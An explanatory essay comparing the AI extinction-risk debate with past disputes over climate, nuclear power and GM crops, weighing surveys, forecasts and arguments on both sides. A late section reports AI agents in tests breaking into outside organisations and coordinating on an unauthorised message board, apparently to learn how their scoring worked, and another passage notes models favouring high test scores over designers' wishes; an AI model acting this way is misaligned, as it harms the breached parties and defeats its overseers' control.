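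The posts did not settle policy either. By October the leading AI companies had promised at the White House to police themselves, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Liron Shapira's notes for the podcast episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

*The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a 2026 column in The Dossier, makes a more careful case and names people who have warned about both climate change and AI, including the climate writer Bill McKibben and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. It argues that activists learned from climate change to make predictions nobody can refute, because they are right if the disaster comes and can say the warning came just in time if it doesn't. The column is correct that some predicted dates passed without a disaster, such as those for an ice-free Arctic, but it picks the failures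 and leaves out temperature projections, which anyone can check.

The column then tests a claim about jobs rather than extinction. Senator Bernie Sanders's committee reported that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The column answers with research that has found little disruption so far, but that decade has barely begun. The column also blames weak hiring of junior staff on employers who believed the warnings, an argument that could also be used to explain away later job losses.

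Some critics of climate campaigners take the AI warnings seriously. The British writer Andrew Doyle mocks the ecologist Guy McPherson, who predicted that no humans would be left by 2026, but says AI is different because many of the warnings come from people who built the systems. McPherson is easy to mock because his forecast went far beyond anything in the IPCC's reports. Exxon's scientists are a better comparison for Doyle's argument, because they also worked for the industry whose product worried them.

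### Whether the danger would be slow

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group. The following month David Moschella replied in *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, published by ITIF, the Washington think tank that gave out the mock "Luddite" awards.

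Moschella thought climate change was a much better analogy for AI than pandemics or nuclear war. Like fossil fuels, AI is widely used and very useful, and he expected its harms to build up gradually. Decades of warnings, scientific panels and summits had produced gradual change on climate, and he recommended the same for AI.

His account leaves out the extra warming, lasting for centuries, that the slow response to climate change has caused. Climate change is also a good model for AI only if AI's dangers arrive slowly, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, accepts the comparison for gradual progress in AI. He says the equivalent of an AI system improving itself very quickly would be a temperature rise of 100 degrees in a week.

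### Nuclear power and GM crops as lessons about caution

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, drew his lesson from nuclear power. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he wrote that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He also wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

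Germany's experience is the best evidence for Andreessen's argument. Coal replaced much of the country's lost nuclear output, and the smoke killed people. But his history is wrong. The precautionary principle is usually traced to West German air pollution policy in the early 1970s. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, largely because costs had risen sharply and demand had slowed.

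Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, made a similar but more modest point in *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023). He wrote that opponents of nuclear power had been certain they were saving the world but had instead left it dependent on fossil fuels. He took this to show that people who feel sure about a frightening technology can be badly wrong, but he did not claim that AI was safe.

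The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered him that month in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. Alexander agreed about nuclear power but said that the worst outcomes were not comparable. If a society tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, it will suffer some accidents and end up much richer. If it tries ten technologies that each have an even chance of killing everybody, its chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. Gains from one technology can make up for losses from another only if people survive. The disagreement is about whether extinction is a realistic outcome of AI, and the history of nuclear power doesn't help answer that question.

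GM crops come up less often. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their forecasts, listed GM food and nuclear energy in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) among the valuable technologies that societies had held back. She cites them as evidence that restraint is possible, whereas Andreessen treats restraint as the harm. But GM crops spread widely outside Europe despite its moratorium, so they show that one region can refuse a technology, which is much easier than stopping it everywhere. Other campaigners prefer the precedent of the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, held a conference there and named its AI principles after the place.

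### The charge of denial

Yampolskiy adapted his definition of "AI risk denial" from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He defines it as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". He says climate denial caused dangerous delays by governments and AI risk denial could do the same. He also compares AI researchers and companies, whose income depends on AI, with oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better".

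Yampolskiy's argument is weakest in its claim of a consensus. He finds one in the AI safety community and in open letters, and discounts most AI researchers because they are not specialists in safety. Climate specialists do agree more than other scientists do, which is a precedent for giving specialists more weight. But the counts of climate papers covered everyone who published on the subject, whatever they believed, while many people go into AI safety because they are already worried. Yampolskiy himself reports that a 2009 panel of AI experts was sceptical about a large-scale loss of control.

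He calls it denial to reject the dangers of existing systems, but accepts "skepticism" as a fair word for doubts about future superintelligent ones, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey, draws the line differently. It counts people as denialists if they dismiss the danger altogether, and as sceptics if they accept that AI could do harm but doubt how much. These sceptics resemble climate lukewarmers, whom campaigners have often called deniers anyway.

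McKibben said he signed the 2023 statement because the world had failed to heed early warnings about climate change 35 years earlier, and it would be "smart to actually think this one through". His own book *The End of Nature*, published in 1989, was one of those early warnings. The fact that ignored climate warnings proved right is a reason to investigate warnings about AI, but it does not make them likely to be true.

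Robinson Meyer, a climate journalist, compared an AI laboratory with Exxon in his article *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (Heatmap, 2026). He asked readers to imagine a company whose own researcher concludes that its product threatens humanity, then identified it as Exxon in the late 1970s. A senior scientist there had warned that the world might face hard choices about energy in five to ten years. A decade later, Meyer wrote, executives chose to spread doubt instead of warning the public.

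The internal documents support most of this, although Exxon did not keep its research secret. Meyer also saw differences. The physics of warming was simple enough for Exxon to forecast, while fear of AI rests on "a story about exponential change". Many people inside AI companies, including Anthropic's leaders, are voicing their concerns publicly. He found a closer parallel in diplomacy, because the United States has to persuade China that limits on AI are not meant to hold it back, just as it had to with limits on emissions.

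John Robson, a Canadian commentator who rejects the alarm about climate, quotes Meyer at length to attack him. Robson says Exxon's campaign amounted to a few full-page newspaper advertisements, most of which only asked for proof. That leaves out the chief executive's speech in Beijing and the petroleum institute's 1998 plan. Robson's stronger argument is that nobody could have hidden a danger that scientists and politicians had discussed in public for 30 years.

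### Companies that warn about their own product

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks the Exxon comparison is misleading because AI companies talk about a future catastrophe, whereas tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research and the nuclear industry always played down its accidents. In his view, talk of catastrophe makes present harms such as discrimination and faked images look small, and supports the companies' claim that only they can control the technology. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

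This explains why the companies might welcome talk of extinction, but it doesn't show that they invented it. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret meeting like the tobacco executives' in 1953, and he cites no internal memo. His main example, a March 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models, came from the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk signed it, but so did many academics, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not. The fear is also older than the companies. Prospect, which shares the suspicion that the industry has set the terms of the debate, traces the fear to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and further back.

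Trump took the opposite view of the companies' interests, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". In November 2026, two months after Amodei's essay, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*. The sale is compatible with Kayser-Bril's theory, but it may only mean that buyers expected large profits regardless of what Amodei said.

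### Rival dangers and failed apocalypses

Grist mainly criticises Anthropic for saying little about its own contribution to climate change, although the company has reportedly agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired power for its data centres. The article adds that fear of AI has drowned out concern about global warming. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to human survival, told the journalist Chico Harlan, in *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟*, that AI was more likely than climate change to end humanity. Leah Stokes, an American professor of environmental policy, replied to such claims that climate change is not hypothetical and is already killing people. Both can be right, because Ord is talking about extinction and Stokes about present deaths. In *Our house is on fire*, the newsletter writers Bhattacharya and Bera accept that the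 odds people quote for an AI catastrophe deserve attention, but call the mathematics behind them unscientific.

Schliesser focuses on what AI pessimists could learn from the climate movement, and does not try to explain why the two groups of pessimists overlap so little. AI pessimists hope to align AI with human values, but the climate movement has struggled because people could not align with one another on who should pay and what kind of society they want. He finds the AI side incurious about that failure. This is a good point, although "failure" is too strong, since policy and technology have lowered the warming that scientists expect.

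In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor puts both groups into a longer history. After the First World War, people feared that ever more destructive weapons would end civilisation. Later they feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, nuclear winter and global warming, and now they fear AI. He sees the same steps each time. Thinkers describe something that would be fatal if taken to an extreme, some of them suggest that it could happen within a decade or two, and popular writers drop the qualifications. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest. He argues that the error is to conclude that something will happen soon because it is possible.

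One of his examples is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. The scenario needed a clarification that 2027 was only the most likely single year, and that the median forecasts behind it ran from 2028 to 2032. Readers made a similar mistake with RCP8.5, taking a high case for the expected one.

Landau-Taylor treats some of the older cases unfairly. He credits the normal operation of industry with ending smog and replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but governments required those changes after warnings from scientists. He says people have lost interest in global warming, yet in a 2025 Gallup poll a record share of Americans expected it to seriously threaten them in their lifetime. Any list of predicted apocalypses will also contain only failed predictions, since nobody would survive a correct one to write the list. He does say that people should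 judge each prediction on its technical merits.

### Alexander and Pinker

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that talk of doom is itself harmful. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he asked why people who expect the end of the world would bother to give up fossil fuels. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. *A detailed critique of one section*, posted on the forum LessWrong, answers that writers on these risks do think about despair and often stress hope. The survey cannot show that warnings caused the attitude, because gloomy people may be more likely to believe them. The large experiment on climate messages gives Pinker some support, since participants who saw the frightening message did less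 of the task that paid for trees.

Pinker was harsher about the AI warnings. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that their supporters stack "one dubious assumption after another". In September 2026 Alexander, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20 percent, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that the dangers of AI were real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

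IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of a Harvard psychologist's letter, reports that he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He wants careful engineering, independent oversight and legal liability. He still thinks stories of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate.

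Alexander replied by checking Pinker's old forecasts, much as dana1981 had checked the climate contrarians'. Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would improve much further, and each new generation of models proved him wrong. Pinker had also objected that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing. Alexander cited research in which one common factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' test scores.

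Alexander won that part of the argument, and Pinker had already conceded some of it. But a poor forecast of what AI can do doesn't settle whether it will turn on people, just as Michaels could accept the greenhouse effect and still dispute the harm. Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom".

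## Where AI risk resembles the earlier disputes and where it does not

These comparisons depend on the AI dispute being similar enough to the earlier ones to end as one of them did. Several features of AI weaken the comparison with past alarmism, with past denial, or with both.

| Feature | How AI differs | Comparison it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Physical mechanism | The feared systems do not exist yet | Denial |
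| Record of harm | A few years of use instead of decades | Alarmism |
| Expert opinion | Estimates run from almost 0 to almost 100 percent | Both |
| Who gives the warning | The companies that make the product | Both |
| Speed and reversibility | The harm might be sudden and permanent | Alarmism |
| Control | The hazard might work around its controls | Alarmism |
| Entrenchment | Companies and users already rely on it | Alarmism |
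| Party | American voters did not divide over it in 2025 | Denial |

### Missing measurements

In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall showed that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and scientists have since checked climate forecasts based on that fact against measured temperatures. Nobody can measure an AI system far more capable than people, because nobody has built one. The case for an AI catastrophe depends on three forecasts: companies will build such systems, the systems will pursue aims that nobody intended, and people will fail to stop them. Someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps happen, should put the danger at 12.5 percent, while someone who gives each step 80 percent should put it at about 51 percent. Someone who arrives at a low number is doubting a forecast, which is different from rejecting measurements, as people do when they say the world is not warming.

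The lack of data also weakens the comparison between AI warnings and the fear of reactors. Critics can call the fear of reactors exaggerated because researchers have studied deaths from nuclear power over decades and thousands of reactor-years. Chatbots reached the general public only in late 2022, and a few years of mostly harmless use are weak evidence about the safety of much stronger systems.

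### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share who gave at least 10 percent ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 percent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. About half of the researchers gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

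Climate papers overwhelmingly attribute warming to humans, and most scientists call GM food safe. AI researchers have no comparable agreement that the risk is high or that it is low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures that run from under 0.01 percent, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent for Yampolskiy. A researcher who estimates 2 percent or 30 percent is therefore not defying a consensus. But the typical researcher gives the danger a one in ten chance, so President Trump's word "hoax" does not fit it.

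The survey has serious weaknesses. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (about 10 percent) and kept 1,580. Interest in the subject may affect who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience put the danger at 50.5 percent on average before anyone had spoken, though the organisers worded the question a little differently. The answers also depend heavily on wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date at 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, so a gap of 56 years suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

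Some headline figures concern much smaller disasters than extinction. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 percent. Catastrophic harm meant mass casualties or losses above $100 billion, and the Fukushima accident would meet the cost threshold. Researchers can also expect both danger and benefit from AI. In an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, described in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 64 percent found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

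### Warnings from inside the companies

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn the public about the risks of their own industry, so they are a poor match for both Exxon and the usual picture of an alarmist, a campaigner attacking someone else's industry.

Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, says executives still "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but admit to fear in private (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). If he is right, they are understating a danger they believe in, which is a mild version of what Exxon did. His word alone cannot establish this, and in Exxon's case it took internal documents.

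A company can also warn about a danger and withhold the evidence for it. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. One of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion, much as they could not check Monsanto's unpublished glyphosate studies, though withholding the data does not show that the conclusion is wrong.

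Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to treating the people who build AI as the natural experts on its dangers. She told Prospect that news coverage takes insiders at their word and puts critics in a "sceptics box". Building a model teaches someone how it behaves in tests, but little about how governments, armies or hospitals would respond to a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

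### Speed and control

Each of the earlier disputes left time to correct mistakes. Europe resumed approving GM crops, Belgium kept two reactors open, and climate modellers replaced their worst scenario. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI, says that climate change left decades to respond but AI may not. Speaking for himself, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months an AI disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Most people who share his concerns think such extreme risks are a few years away, according to Mother Jones.

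If they are right, the nuclear precedent fails because, as Alexander argued, people could not recover from the mistake, and a long delay would do more damage than it has done with climate change. But OpenAI's data suggest slower progress. On a measure similar to METR's, the company found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress.

Carbon dioxide and radiation do not respond to attempts to control them. Weeds do, in a limited way. They evolved resistance to glyphosate, although Monsanto's scientists had expected that they would not. An AI agent might go further and search for a way around a restriction within hours. This also limits what a safety test can prove. A rat in a feeding trial cannot choose its tumour rate, but AI models have already shown a tendency to put a high test score ahead of their designers' wishes, so a model that passes a test may behave differently elsewhere.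 Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, quotes an analyst who noted that OpenAI called its latest model safer than its predecessors, but that it might also be less transparent.

### Money and parties

Europeans could refuse GM crops with little inconvenience because shoppers hardly noticed the difference. Nobody could give up fossil fuels so easily, because transport, heating and industry all ran on them. AI is becoming similarly hard to give up. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6 billion to $30 billion during 2025. Share prices fell in September 2026 on news that AI development might slow (The Indian Express, 2026). Andreessen's fear that AI will stall as nuclear power did therefore seems unlikely to come true for products already on sale. Future systems are easier to stop because they need huge data centres, which many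 voters do not want nearby.

American politicians have begun to divide over AI much as they did over climate. Trump dismissed the warnings, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' request for regulation a potential "Trojan horse". House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said the danger was real, and many Democrats want stronger rules. Voters had not divided by 2025, when the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republican and Democratic voters were similarly close on global warming in the late 1990s, before the gap between them opened. A voter who doubts the danger of AI today probably isn't doing so out of party loyalty, so "denier" is a poor description.

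The public seems more worried about AI than the specialists are, as it was about GM food, whereas on climate it was less convinced than the specialists. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent of 1,770 American adults told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents to another poll, in September 2026, saw a moderate risk of this. The typical AI researcher puts the probability at 10 percent. The comparison is rough because "somewhat likely" is not a probability.

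### AI forecasts that have come due

The skill score used for temperature forecasts also works for forecasts of AI. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The forecasts below come from *AI 2027*, from a survey of 421 people described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and from a panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

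| Forecast | Start | Forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: software repair test, mid-2025 (%) | 72 | 85 | 74.5 | −3.2 |
| 421 people: hard mathematics test, 2025 (%) | 2 | 40 | 40.7 | 0.98 |
| 421 people: hacking test, 2025 (%) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 0.57 |
| 421 people: revenue rate of three AI companies, 2025 ($ billion) | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 0.44 |
| 421 people: Americans naming technology as the top national problem, 2025 (%) | 0.38 | 2 | 0.625 | −4.6 |
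| Expert panel: hard programming test, 2026 (%) | 7 | 14 | At least 33 | At most 0.27 |

Three quarters of the 421 forecasters gave more than a 10 percent chance that highly capable AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their forecasts were too low on hacking and revenue, almost exactly right on mathematics, and much too high on public concern. If worry had made them exaggerate, their forecasts should have been consistently too high.

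The expert panel forecast too little progress. In late 2025 its median member expected the best score on the programming test to reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14 and 33 percent is about three problems. But the panel also underestimated progress on a broader measure, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours early that year.

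Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and his co-author Eli Lifland have graded their scenario several times by comparing how long each development took with how long the scenario allowed. OpenAI, for example, reached a valuation of $500 billion about six months after they published the scenario. They had expected it to take about two months, so this was roughly a third of the forecast pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, or 75 percent if individual predictions are averaged instead of categories. They deserve credit for publishing a low grade for their own work.

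In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their grades to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they had also dropped some old predictions from the count, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. METR then guessed in its report that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's share of the increase is 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7, so AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), that is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

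So a scenario that critics called alarmist was too fast by its authors' grading in February and, on this one measure, too slow in November. The November grade rests on a single company and a partly redacted report, and critics have better data supporting a lower grade. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google. On real work at those companies, models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes respectively, whereas the original scenario had them completing tasks that take people months by now. Some of that gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the work can be up to ten times faster, but Naam puts the gap at more than a hundredfold, so most of it remains.

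Sceptics have made dated forecasts too. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) says that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will not be meaningfully improving itself. Critics can check those claims then, if they agree on what "scary" and "meaningfully" mean.

### What the scores say about catastrophe

A good record of predicting test scores and revenue is evidence that a forecaster understands how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't settle whether AI will turn on people, and neither did Pinker's poor record. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the claim that a model is safe.

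Time will not settle the question quickly either. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 10 percent chance, another gives it 1 percent, and an onlooker considers them equally credible. If ten years pass safely, the onlooker should favour the second person by only 52 to 48, because the first had given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent. Ten safe years would discredit a forecaster who had given extinction a 99 percent chance, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, sets no date and makes a claim about what happens if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

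The most important predictions about AI cannot be checked yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and marks his prediction of runaway growth in AI capabilities between 2027 and 2029 as "pending". Some experts expect slower progress than he does. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The panel has underestimated progress before, which is a reason to discount its reassurance somewhat, but its errors about this year's test scores do not show that the company heads are right about superintelligence.

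### The break-ins of 2026

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The researchers running the test had not known. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

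People who fear a loss of control see a small version of the disaster they predicted. Software agents worked together against the intentions of the people in charge, and stronger agents doing the same would be harder to stop. Sceptics see a security failure. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, and the barriers around them were faulty. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, a much narrower aim than seizing power. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that building rules around a "future fantasy" distracts from governing the technology that already exists.

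An event supports a theory only to the extent that it was more likely under that theory than under the alternatives. Suppose break-ins like these were certain to happen if AI were on course to escape control, and 50 percent likely otherwise because of careless testing. Someone who had put the chance that AI was on that course at 10 percent should then raise it to about 18 percent. Evidence that agents had hidden their actions from their operators, or carried on after an order to stop, would justify a larger increase, because careless testing would be less likely to produce that behavior.

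The break-ins are much stronger evidence about present safeguards. Before July a company could say that its tests kept agents contained, but that turned out to be false. The charge of denial is fair against anyone who still says that AI agents cannot act against their makers' instructions, because that means rejecting documented events, but not against someone who accepts the events and still thinks extinction very unlikely.

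Researchers can work out an accident rate for reactors by dividing the number of disasters by the years of operation, but nobody can yet do this for AI. Outsiders would need to know how many tests the companies ran and how many went wrong, and access for groups like METR still depends mostly on company policy.

### Three cases and a base rate

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. On a crude count, the main warning was right about climate change and mostly wrong about GM food and reactors, so one warning in three came true. If these three disputes were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 91 percent, which is too wide to rule out much.

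These disputes are also not a random sample. They are famous because they lasted for decades, and a warning that scientists quickly confirmed or refuted would not have lasted that long. Other lists of warnings give very different rates of false alarms. Landau-Taylor's list of predicted apocalypses consists of failures. Two researchers writing for the European Environment Agency in 2013 examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged only four to be real false alarms. Each list suits the argument it supports, since the agency favours precaution and Landau-Taylor was writing against panic.

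Some AI warnings also differ in that they concern human extinction, which few serious critics of GM crops or nuclear power stations predicted. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and end humanity, but physicists overwhelmingly rejected the idea. Extinction warnings that a large part of the relevant field takes seriously are rare. Nuclear war is the obvious earlier example, and there are too few such cases to estimate how often these warnings prove right.

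Counting individual claims instead of whole disputes gives a larger sample, but the claims are not independent. Gore's date for an ice-free Arctic came from Maslowski's work, so listing both as failed forecasts would count much the same mistake twice.
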